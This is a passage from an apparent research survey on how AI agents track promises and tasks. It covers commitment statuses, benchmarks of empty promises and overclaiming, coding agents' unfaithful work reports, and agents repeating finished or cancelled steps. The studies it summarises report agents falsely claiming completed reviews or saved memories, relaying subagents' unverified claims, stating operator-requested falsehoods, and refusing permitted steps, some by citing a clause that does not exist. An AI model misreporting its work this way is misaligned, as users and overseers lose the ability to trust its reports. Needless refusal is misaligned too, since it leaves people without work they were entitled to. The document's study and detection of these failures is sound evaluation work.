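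The forwarding rule depends on who needs to know. If the creditor can tell that a commitment has been created, detached or violated, the debtor must be able to find out, because the debtor has to act. If the debtor can tell that the commitment has been discharged or has expired, the creditor must be able to find out, so that it can stop expecting the result. Tosca lets the parties pass on this information but can't make them do so. In the chairs example, the user should tell the agent when the budget is approved, and the agent should tell the user when the supplier confirms the order.

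### The same method applied to the chairs

The chair example has no deadlines, so its status depends only on which events have occurred.

| Event | Commitment to order 40 | Commitment to order 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the user asks for 40 chairs once the budget is approved, and the agent agrees | Conditional | None |
| Tuesday: the user changes the number to 30, and the agent agrees | Released | Conditional |
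| Wednesday: the company approves the budget | Released | Detached |
| Wednesday: the supplier confirms an order for 30 chairs | Released | Discharged |

If the agent runs the query in a session on Thursday, it finds no open commitment, so it doesn't buy 40 chairs. Monday's note can stay in the log unchanged because it only records the event that created the first commitment.

The effect of a gap in the log depends on which event is missing. Without the supplier's confirmation, the order for 30 looks detached and the agent may place it again. Without Tuesday's message, the agent still appears to owe an order for 40, and Wednesday's purchase doesn't satisfy it. In both cases, a closed task looks open because commitments persist by default until an event ends them. If a trigger such as the approval is missing, the agent keeps waiting for something that has already happened and may drop a task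 that is due.

### Writing "done" and deriving "discharged"

A status derived from events comes with its reasons, so a later session or a user can trace it back to the supplier's confirmation. If Wednesday's session had only written "chairs: done", Thursday's session couldn't tell whether the supplier had confirmed the order or the agent had only filled in the form. If the confirmation turns out to be for 13 chairs, correcting that event also corrects the derived status.

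An agent can still log its own report of completion, but no rule should let that event end the commitment to order chairs.

Deriving a status from events takes more work than recording it directly. Someone has to decide that "make it 30" releases the agent from one commitment and creates another, and the event calculus doesn't help with that decision. Someone also has to decide which events fulfil which promises. In the printer example, Chesani and colleagues wrote a rule that work on the printer fulfils the promise to repair it, so a technician who worked on the printer but failed to fix it would still discharge the commitment. An agent would make a similar mistake if its rules counted submitting an order form as placing an order. For "chairs that people find comfortable", the only useful event may be someone's verdict after sitting on them.

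A log of the agent's actions can also give early warning of a broken promise. Pereira and colleagues wrote a program that a creditor can use to monitor a debtor. After each action, it estimates whether the debtor has moved closer to the goal. It uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every successful plan. For instance, a truck that has to deliver a box must first have the box on board. If too many actions fail to bring the goal closer, the program classifies the commitment as abandoned. It detected abandonment in nearly all the cases they tested, but these were standard planning problems where the observer could see every action, which a user of an AI agent rarely can.

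### Why a change of mind doesn't end a promise

A debtor that abandons its plan still owes the result, which is how a promise differs from a private goal. A well-known rule for private goals comes from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who in 1990 defined a persistent goal as one that an agent keeps until it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible. In a variant, the agent may also drop the goal when it no longer believes in the reason for having it.

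The rule suits an agent's private plans, such as a comparison of suppliers that nobody asked for. But each of its conditions can lead the agent to a wrong conclusion about a promise. The agent may believe it has ordered the chairs when the payment failed. It may conclude the order is impossible because its usual supplier has none, although the user would accept another supplier. Or it may read that the office is moving and decide that nobody needs chairs, when the user wants them for the new building. In the last two cases, the agent should tell the user what it has learned and let the user decide whether to release it from the promise.

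Singh allows a debtor to cancel a commitment, but cancelling is an act towards the other party, under rules that may forbid it or require compensation. An agent that changes its mind without telling anyone has not cancelled its commitment.

Levesque, Cohen and José Nunes proposed a stricter rule for teams, in which a joint commitment ends only when the members mutually believe that it is off. Mutual belief means that each member believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. Singh objected that the parties generally can't establish such a belief through messages that may arrive late, as most emails may. To end a public commitment, the creditor only has to release the debtor.

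### Nine statuses for language-model agents

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to teams of language-model agents. In this system, an agent that needs help delegates part of its work to another agent. Each delegation is a commitment with one of nine statuses. The delegator is the creditor and the delegatee is the debtor.

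| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Requested | The delegator has proposed a task, and the delegatee owes nothing yet |
| Agreed | The delegatee has accepted, but the trigger may not have occurred |
| Detached | The trigger has occurred |
| Executing | The delegatee has reported that work is under way |
| Discharged | The delegator has checked that the result meets the agreed criteria |
| Violated | The delegator has verified a missed result or a broken constraint |
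| Cancelled | The delegator has ended the commitment before verified fulfilment |
| Released | The delegator has let the delegatee off, with no violation recorded |
| Expired | The deadline or period of validity has ended with the commitment unresolved |

"Cancelled" here means that the creditor ended the task, whereas in Singh's scheme it is the debtor who cancels. None of the nine statuses is reserved for a delegatee that backs out. Anyone who combines records from two systems would need to check who ended a "cancelled" task.

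A commitment's next status depends on its current status, the new event and the terms that both agents accepted. Each event records who acted, which version of the agreement it concerns and what evidence supports it. When a delegatee submits finished work, the status doesn't change until the delegator checks the evidence against the agreed criteria. If the evidence is too weak, the commitment stays open, and the delegator can't record a violation for that reason alone. An event from an agent without the necessary authority has no effect.

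With version numbers, a session that sent a message based on Monday's agreement about the chairs would get an error identifying Tuesday's version as current. The system also ignores duplicate messages and doesn't let an agent move a discharged commitment back to "executing".

Singh wanted a commitment's discharge to depend on the state of the world, whereas Nguyen and colleagues let the delegator decide. Under their approach, finished work that nobody has checked remains open, and a careless delegator can close an unfinished task.

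Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on Claw-Eval, a set of 300 tasks in which tools sometimes fail. They divided the tools among 16 agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the system scored 72.8 out of 100, against 66.5 for the best of ten other methods. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, it scored 63.0 against 44.3. In 35.2% of the runs they analysed, an unresolved dependency stopped the agents from closing a task too early.

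They also tested the system with GPT-5.4, removing one part at a time. Without the life cycle of statuses, the task score fell from 72.8 to 56.6. The responsibility score fell from 82.8 to 47.8, its largest drop from any of the seven changes. This score averages how often agents report a failure, how often they change course after one, how often the change works, and how much of the task they complete.

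These results suggest that explicit statuses help agents recover when a tool fails. They are weaker evidence about tracking promises, because Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often a recorded status was correct. The researchers also removed the whole life cycle at once, so the drop could come from losing the evidence checks or from having no statuses.

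## Can an agent's word be trusted when it promises or reports a task?

Rules that derive a commitment's status from a log of events give the right answer only if the log is accurate, and an agent supplies many of the entries itself. When the agent writes "I'll remind you tomorrow", a program that reads the conversation will record an open commitment, even if nothing in the agent's software can send a reminder. The record then shows an open task that no session will ever carry out. If the agent writes "Done" after skipping the work, a program that doesn't check the work will record the task as finished, though the agent still owes it.

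### Promises that nothing can carry out

Searle held that a promise is defective if the speaker can't perform the promised act. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to chatbots and agents. It defines a promise as feasible if the agent can take some sequence of steps that would carry out the promised action after the trigger occurs and within the time allowed. Otherwise, the promise is an empty commitment.

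Whether a commitment is feasible depends on the agent's tools and on whether the software around it lets it act after its turn ends, schedule actions for later, keep memory between sessions, and assign work to other people. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control.) These conditions are all settled before the agent speaks, so an operator can detect an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it, whereas a broken promise shows up only later.

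Tang and colleagues sort empty commitments by what the agent lacks. In a capability failure, the agent has no way to perform the action, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the agent won't be running and nothing will wake it. In an agentive failure, the promise depends on a person the agent can't direct, as in "A colleague will call you back".

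A feasible promise still needs something to make it happen. It is anchored if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn, such as one that creates a reminder, and unanchored if the agent only makes the promise. An agent can also claim that it has already acted instead of making a promise. The table shows how the same reply to "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" is classified in two deployments.

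| Reply | Agent without a scheduler | Agent with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you tomorrow morning", with no tool call | Empty commitment | Unanchored promise |
| The same words, with a call that creates the reminder | Not possible | Anchored promise |
| "Done! Reminder set for 9 am", with no tool call | False claim | False claim |
| "I can't set reminders" | Honest refusal | Needless refusal |

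Whether an agent can keep a promise depends as much on what triggers the action as on the action itself. An agent that says "I'll order the chairs when you tell me the budget is approved" needs only an ordering tool, because the user's message will start it again. If that message opens a new session, the agent also needs a stored note. An agent that says "I'll order them as soon as the budget is approved" needs something that watches for the approval and wakes it. Tang and colleagues therefore count promises that wait for the user's next message separately.

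An empty promise may still create a commitment. In Singh's camera example, Bianca owed Alessia the camera whether or not she meant her offer. By the same reasoning, an agent that promises a reminder owes it even if it has no way to send it. Deleting the entry from the record wouldn't help the user, who would still expect the reminder. The agent has to tell the user that it can't keep the promise.

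### How often agents make empty promises

Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests for something to happen later. The requests covered reminders, monitoring ("Tell me when the CI run on my PR finishes"), callbacks, deliveries at a set time, and facts to remember for the next conversation. The researchers took 114 from voice-assistant commands and 26 from customer-support messages, and wrote the other 153 from templates. They also searched two large logs of chatbot conversations but found nothing usable, because people mostly ask chatbots for text.

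They put the requests to four small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B). Each model ran in five setups with simulated tools. In the version below, the models saw descriptions of their tools but were not told whether they would run again or remember anything. A reply failed if it contained an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false claim.

| Setup | Failed replies |
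|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools such as a clock, a calculator and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass cases to a human team | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. Ministral failed most often, at 59.7%, and Qwen least, at 35.5%. The models could also refuse honestly or tell the user how to get the result another way, and did so in 41.2% of replies.

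Each added tool removed only the failures it addressed. With a scheduler, temporal failures fell from 54.8% of the models' promises to 0.2%, but the models still promised to email people and remember things. In the setup without tools, promises on behalf of colleagues rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of all promises when Tang et al. told the models to act as customer support for a utility company.

The failures in the memory setup would do the most harm to a record of commitments. Llama called the memory tool in 62.8% of its replies. The other three models called it in fewer than 20%, and in 10.9% to 15.7% of replies they told the user they had saved a preference when they had not. A later session would have no note of the preference, and the user would have no reason to repeat it.

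The 45.9% figure depends heavily on the mix of requests. Across both the general and the customer-support roles, models without tools failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of the voice commands and 12.0% of the support messages. They failed on 82.0% of the requests to remember something, nearly all of which were templates. In real conversations from 2023 and 2024, when few users asked a chatbot to do anything later, the researchers' software found only 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. People checked 49 of these and confirmed seven.

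The software that labelled the replies also labelled too many of them as failures. It combined fixed rules with OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol. Tang and colleagues checked its labels against those of two human annotators on 300 replies, and the annotators agreed with 69% of the failures it flagged. Even if every such disagreement is counted in the models' favour, the failure rate without tools is at least 31.5%.

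The researchers ran the same test on GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model. Without tools, it failed in 4.4% of replies, and in 81.6% of replies it told the user plainly what it couldn't do. It made no false claims of action in 5,860 replies. But it graded its own answers, and the human annotators had labelled only replies from the four small models. Self-grading seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, though the exact figure is less reliable than the others.

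It is less clear whether the frontier model promises tasks without scheduling them when it could. When it had a scheduler, it made the necessary call in 34.8% of replies and often asked a question first. Only 1.2% of its promises lacked the necessary call (confidence interval 0% to 4%), compared with 7.6% for the small models.

Those percentages leave out replies like "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?" The detection software had classified these as promises, although the user hadn't yet given a time and the request was, in Winograd's terms, still in state 2. A program that builds a commitment record from conversations could easily make the same mistake and list a reminder with no time.

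### Three fixes and the useful requests they block

Tang and colleagues measured how many failures each remedy removed and how many feasible requests it caused the agent to refuse, since an agent can avoid empty promises by refusing everything. The least demanding remedy gave the model a short description of when it runs, what it remembers and whom it can contact. The next instructed the model to call the right tool immediately and never promise an action it hadn't scheduled. The most demanding ran the detection software on every reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives changes in percentage points for the four small models.

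| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helped only when the agent had no way to fulfill the request. A model told that it would not run again stopped promising reminders, but the same paragraph didn't get it to use a scheduler when it had one. The instructions removed far more failures, but they also led the model to refuse to set reminders that it could have set.

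Rewriting looks like the best of the three, but the software that chose which replies to rewrite also scored the results, which probably inflated rewriting's score. With a memory tool, rewriting raised needless refusals by 5.0 points. It also doesn't change the agent's tool calls, so a user who asked for a reminder gets an honest message but no reminder. A harness could instead send the flagged reply back to the agent and tell it to make the missing call, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

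### Reports of work the agent did not do

False reports matter more for long-running agents, because a task that appears closed is rarely checked again. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which compares an agent's final report with the log of its actions. It consists of five file reviews: planning a software team's next block of work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, a security audit, an infrastructure review, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready to release. The files for each review fit within every model's context window, and no tools were broken or files hidden. The prompt asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

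Twelve models attempted each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, ran in their developers' own command-line programs. The four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if a tool had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. A search for "password" across the whole folder would count as touching every file in which it matched a unique line. Lines read by a subagent, a second agent to which the first hands part of the work, also counted. An agent that had seen one unique line of a 500-line file could therefore say it had read the file without the researchers counting this against it.

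Even by this standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and they covered every line in only 19.3%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's report with a list of the untouched files. In 80.4% of these runs the report was misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

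Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files, such as errors that a reader could find only by connecting evidence from several places. The last column shows how often agents failed to report these defects.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
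| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The misses came from unread evidence, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and almost never otherwise. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete had the highest miss rate, partly because these admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. But their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

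In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegating work to subagents. More runs touched every file when delegation was required, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

The researchers suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, since a grader who sees only the final message can't tell finished work from a confident claim, but they did not test this explanation. They made the reviews demanding, with large folders and scattered evidence, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates apply to long, tedious work and are little guide to how often an agent would misreport a single order for chairs.

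### What goes wrong in everyday coding reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides less artificial evidence, drawn from recorded conversations between software developers and their agents. The researchers sampled 435 work reports and compared each claim with the conversation and tool results that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the evidence or went beyond it, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. The developers worked in public repositories and chose to share their logs, so results may differ for company projects.

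To find out what kinds of mistake agents make, Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some fell into more than one category:

- Overstated success (69.3%): the agent claimed more than its work had achieved.
- Misreported observations (13.3%): the agent gave a wrong number, action or test result.
- Faulty explanations (12.4%): the agent presented a guess about a cause as fact, or stated a wrong technical rule.
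- Misattributed evidence (8.3%): the agent credited real work or a real result to the wrong file, version or place.

Mistakes that nobody noticed are missing from this collection, so the shares may not hold for unfaithful claims in general.

Few of the cases involved invented work. In one, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before adopting it. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch of the main repository, while the pull request was following a branch in the contributor's own copy. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's second attempt also failed to update it. The agent then found the right destination and checked that the pull request pointed to the new work.

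Setting the status to "done" when the tests passed would have been wrong, even though all 225 passes were real. The task required the pull request to contain the merged changes, which could be confirmed only by checking the pull request itself. In a similar case, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check it relied on was for the previous version.

Some of the errors were in the task records themselves. One agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14. When the developer asked how that could be, the agent listed the folder, found ten files, and corrected the count in both the conversation and the project's stored status file. Without the developer's question, the next session would have started with the wrong number.

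After developers challenged the agent, getting a correction took a median of three further messages from them and 5.57 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

Software can find many of these claims if it has the agent's log. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra their categories and had it compare each claim with the log. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. The same model caught only 59.7% when the researchers simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

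### What developers report about their newest models

Developers have begun to measure this behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes both as less likely than earlier models to falsely claim they have finished work, but Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When the company deploying Mythos 5.1 instructs it to state something it knows is false, it complies more often if it expects little harm. If a shop tells its agent to reassure customers, the agent could therefore still falsely tell them that their order is on its way.

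According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that publishes guides to AI products, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, reports how often models wrote dishonest summaries of a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. The rate was 4.6% for Fable 5, 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

These numbers seem hard to reconcile with OverclaimBench, where the same Fable 5 left files unopened in 53 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of them. A likely reason is that the two tests involve different kinds of evidence. A failed test leaves an error message in the model's context, which the model only has to report. An unopened file leaves no such message, so the model has to compare what it read with what it was supposed to read. If this is right, newer agents may be fairly reliable about failures they have seen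 but much less so about steps they skipped, including dropped tasks.

An agent can also repeat another agent's false report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's card for Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims "without verifying them". They also note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that testers found the new models' communication clearer, though clear reports can still be false.

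### Evidence for opening and closing a commitment

An agent's statement about a task is weak evidence of anything except what the agent told the user. A system that tracks commitments should therefore log the statement and look for evidence outside the agent's prose, such as a tool result or an order number, before relying on the status.

| The agent writes | Evidence to look for | If it is missing |
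|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine" | A scheduled reminder with the right date and text | Create the reminder, or tell the user that the agent can't |
| "I'll order 30 chairs once the budget is approved" | A stored commitment, an ordering tool, and a way to learn of the approval | Ask the user to report the approval, or withdraw the promise |
| "The chairs are ordered" | The supplier's confirmation, showing 30 chairs | Keep the task open and check with the supplier |
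| "I've reviewed all the files" | The full list of files, compared with the log of what the agent read | List the files it hasn't read |

Before a system opens or closes a commitment, it should compare the receipt's date, quantity, version and destination with what the agent promised. Tang and colleagues checked only that the agent had called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have counted as anchored. In the pull-request case, the upload produced a genuine receipt, but for the wrong destination. A claim about "all" of something also needs a list made before the work starts, because a log of completed actions doesn't show what the agent left out.

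When work only partly meets the condition of satisfaction, Yang and colleagues recommend storing the established result with its evidence and listing the remaining checks separately. In one of their cases, an agent had started a plugin in an artificial test and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. An accurate entry would have recorded the successful test and listed startup in the real program as a remaining check. Even a complete receipt shows only that the result exists, not that the requester has accepted it.

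Requiring direct evidence for every claim can cause false alarms. The detector built by Yang and colleagues wrongly flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The agent hadn't checked the folder afterwards, but the command had succeeded and normally creates that file, and the human annotators accepted the claim. A system can reasonably accept such inferences for minor steps and require direct confirmation for purchases, messages to other people, and anything that a later session will rely on.

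A missing receipt also doesn't prove that the agent did nothing. The supplier may have accepted the order just before the connection failed. The task should stay open, and the agent should next ask the supplier whether an order exists, because placing a second one could leave the office with 60 chairs.

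## Why do agents repeat finished tasks and carry out cancelled ones?

Agents sometimes repeat a task because they have lost the record of doing it. *T1* (2026), a report on training command-line agents, describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history failed. The agents repeated completed work, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of agents after compaction, found that agents that had lost information or progress often repeated work until they ran out of budget.

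A better record would prevent those repeats, but an agent can also repeat a task when it has a complete and correct record. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how often this happens by varying how the agent received the status of each task while keeping the tasks and the model fixed.

### Steps, statuses and six kinds of error

In these tests, a user gives the agent a plan for a procurement project and then asks for the steps one at a time, often out of order. The state of the project has four parts:

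- V is the set of steps in the plan.
- E is the set of prerequisites. A pair (u, v) in E means that step v requires step u.
- σ gives each step a status: to do, blocked, done or cancelled.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly authorised the agent to repeat for the current request.

Each step's status is determined by rules rather than entered by hand. A step is cancelled if the user has cancelled it, done if a receipt for it exists, blocked if it has an unfinished prerequisite, and otherwise to do. When a step is requested, the agent should carry it out once if it is to do, name the missing prerequisites if it is blocked, and decline if it is cancelled. If the step is done, the agent should confirm this and do nothing more, unless the user has ordered a repeat. An agent can get this wrong in six ways.

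| Error | What the agent does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without authorisation | Acts on a closed task |
| Superseded | Carries out a cancelled step | Acts on a closed task |
| Premature | Carries out a blocked step | Acts on an open task too early |
| Omission | Fails to carry out a requested step that is ready | Drops an open task |
| Unrequested | Carries out a step other than the one requested | Acts without a request |
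| Refused redo | Refuses a repeat that the user has authorised | Drops an open task |

"Superseded" here covers any cancelled step, whether or not another step replaced it.

Each project runs for 44 turns. Midway through, the user cancels one step and removes a prerequisite from another. The user also asks for two blocked steps, twice mentions finished steps as if asking for them, asks how the cancelled step is going, and once actually orders a repeat. Every request has a new work-order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing the step's completion code and the current work-order number. Zhang and colleagues call this line a booking. A program checks bookings by exact match, so no model has to grade another. A project counts as a strict success only if the agent makes none of the six errors.

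### A finished step with a new work-order number

In one ten-step project, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15 and booked it under work order W1941. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance paperwork and gave a new number, W7375. Under the plan, the agent was to perform each step once and only confirm a finished step unless the user explicitly ordered a redo. It should have pointed to W1941 and booked nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran this turn with the status supplied in four ways.

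| What the agent received | What it replied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | A booking line with the new number | Repeated the step |
| The transcript and an accurate checklist | That the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist", then a new booking line | Repeated the step |
| An instruction that the step was done and not to redo it | "already completed under work order #W1941" | Correct |
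| The same instruction, with a gate that could refuse bookings | The old receipt | Correct, with nothing for the gate to refuse |

At turn 37 the user reported a problem with the certificate and told the agent to redo the step. The correct response was to book it again, so an agent that never repeats anything would also fail.

The turn-20 request could be read as a new order. To check the wording of such requests, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the rule from the plan and 94 requests of this kind. By majority vote across three separate sessions, the model classified 90 as reminders and none as new orders. The researchers did not test the wording on people, who might have been less sure.

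### The fresh-order hazard

To find out why agents fail at this point, Zhang and colleagues took 248 such turns from runs where Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from 2025, worked without reasoning. They kept the earlier conversation fixed, changed one thing at a time and sampled eight replies to each version.

| Change | Replies that repeated the step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Accurate checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
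| The same checklist in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context | 21% |
| "Already done, do not redo" added to the user's message | 1% |
| The same instruction in the system prompt | 9% |
| The agent's earlier booking rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
| The agent's earlier reply deleted | 79% |

When the researchers replayed the unchanged turns using the model's single most likely reply, the model repeated the step 52 times. In 42 of these replies, it named the step, checked that the prerequisites were complete, and booked it without mentioning that it was already done. The researchers call this the fresh-order hazard. The agent treats a new mention of a task as a new order, so it checks whether it can do the task now but not whether it still has to.

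An agent handling the chair order could fail in the same way. If the user writes "can you sort out the meeting-room chairs?" on Thursday, the agent may confirm that the budget is approved and order 30 more. Checking the approval was right on Wednesday, but by Thursday the agent needs to check for an existing order. Users of The Coordinator were less likely to make this mistake because a reply belonged to an existing conversation and a new request started another, whereas in ordinary prose a reply and a new request can look the same.

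Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, usually failed differently. In 58 of its 103 repeats, it stated that the step was already done, then wrote a new booking line anyway. When it had to call a tool instead of writing a line, it repeated 2% of the finished steps, compared with 47% in text. The same change lowered the larger model's rate from 21% to 9%. The text-based results therefore overstate how often the smaller model would repeat a real action.

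With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B appeared to book cancelled steps 37 times in 128 ten-step projects. That count fell to zero when Zhang and colleagues excluded codes that the agent had quoted while refusing, so all 37 were refusals with a booking line attached. Such a line could still cause harm if other software read it as an order. The same change reduced the model's repeats of finished steps only from 70 to 64, so it did repeat finished work. The smaller model did carry out some cancelled steps, since its count on fifteen-step projects fell from 29 to 18 rather than to zero.

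### Status shown, instructed or enforced

The study mainly compares the four conditions in the insurance example. With the transcript alone, the agent has to work out the status of each step from the conversation. The checklist condition adds the exact status of every step to each user message. In the instruction condition, software works out which step the user means and adds one line, such as "step s10 is ELIGIBLE. Execute it now." The gate condition also lets the software refuse a booking for a step that is done, cancelled or blocked.

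The checklist comes from the program that generated the project, so it is always right. The instructions and the gate rely on a record that the agent's own model builds from the plan, and this record may contain mistakes. Only a valid booking can mark a step as done in the record. The matcher, a separate call to the model, identifies which step each message refers to and whether the user is ordering a repeat.

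| Strict success | Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Instruction | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Each figure comes from 128 projects. The strict measure magnifies occasional errors because a project has about 16 scored turns and fails if the agent gets any of them wrong. In the first column, the agent with the transcript alone handled 91% of individual turns correctly.

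The gate's score measures the record more than the agent, because a program with no memory that books everything the user asks for would score 0.99 behind the same gate. The gaps between the other conditions also depend on the scoring. If codes quoted in refusals don't count as bookings, the first column becomes 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. The checklist then brings the largest gain, and the difference between the instruction and the gate is no longer statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the strict test with fifteen-step software-release projects, the checklist didn't help, and the scores were 0.48, 0.44, 0.78 and 0.93.

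How well an instruction works depends on where it is placed. Moving it from the user's message to the system prompt cut the larger model's success on ten-step projects from 0.84 to 0.39. Even with the gate, success fell from 0.98 to 0.66, because the gate can block a wrong booking but can't make the agent place the right one.

### What reasoning and stronger models change

The transcript was much more useful when the model reasoned, writing out intermediate steps before it replied. On ten-step projects, reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's success from 0.38 to 0.80. With reasoning, none of the differences between neighbouring conditions remained significant.

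This improvement depended on the sentence in the plan stating that each step is performed once. In an earlier version of the test without that sentence, the same model scored 0.29 with reasoning and 0.27 without. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, succeeded in 16 of 32 projects without the sentence and in all 32 with it. Without reasoning, the sentence raised its successes only from 4 to 11. More reasoning can't tell an agent that a job should be done only once if the user left that out, so it is fairly reasonable for the agent to treat a second request as a new order.

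The DeepSeek samples are small, and the results vary with the order of the requests. Without reasoning or the one-off rule, the model succeeded in 22 of 32 projects under an earlier schedule of requests but only 4 of 32 under a revised one.

Reasoning also introduced errors. Across all the gate runs with Qwen3-235B, the agent declined 17 steps it had been told to carry out. The reasoning version made 12 of these refusals, and in nine of them it cited a "project terminated" clause that did not exist.

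### Why the agent's own record beat an accurate checklist

In another condition, Zhang and colleagues told the agent to keep its own record by writing a status line whenever a step changed. The software showed the agent these lines on later turns but never checked them. Qwen3-235B scored 0.70 on ten-step projects and 0.79 on fifteen-step ones with this record, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 with the accurate checklist.

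The researchers tentatively suggest that writing a status constrains the agent's later behaviour more than reading one does. Their test of individual turns is consistent with this, since the agent repeated far more steps when they deleted its own earlier booking. A comparison of two memory systems, each added to the full transcript, also fits this explanation. With the transcript alone, the success rate on ten-step projects was 0.38. Adding a system that retrieved past exchanges word for word raised it to 0.67. Adding Mem0, which extracted facts and restated them in prose, raised it only to 0.43. Mem0's prose often named the finished step and its receipt number on the same turn that the agent repeated the step.

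These comparisons don't separate who wrote the record from the form it took. Agents may rely more on an exact receipt than on a paraphrase, whoever wrote it. The advantage of the agent's own record also nearly disappears under the more lenient scoring, where it scores 0.81 on ten-step projects, compared with 0.79 for the checklist. In 44 of 46 cases that the researchers examined, the agent repeated a step even though its own record already marked it as done.

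The agent completed at most 2 of 128 projects in any condition when it had only the plan, the last two exchanges and retrieved memories instead of the full conversation. Most errors were omissions. A search for text similar to the current request doesn't reliably find every event that determines what the agent has to do. This matters for an agent that starts each session from stored notes.

### When the gate is wrong

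The gate got its high scores on requests worded much like the steps in the plan. Zhang and colleagues had another model reword every request and retested Qwen3-235B, without reasoning, on 64 fifteen-step projects.

| Strict success | Original wording | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Checklist | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Instruction | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Gate | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The matcher still identified the right step on nearly 98% of turns. Most of its mistakes came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which it linked to a different equipment step. The software's instruction to the agent then listed the requested step as already done or blocked, and the agent followed it. Agents that received the same phrase without an instruction identified the right step, so an agent that follows instructions is more likely to be misled by a wrong instruction than by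 a vague request.

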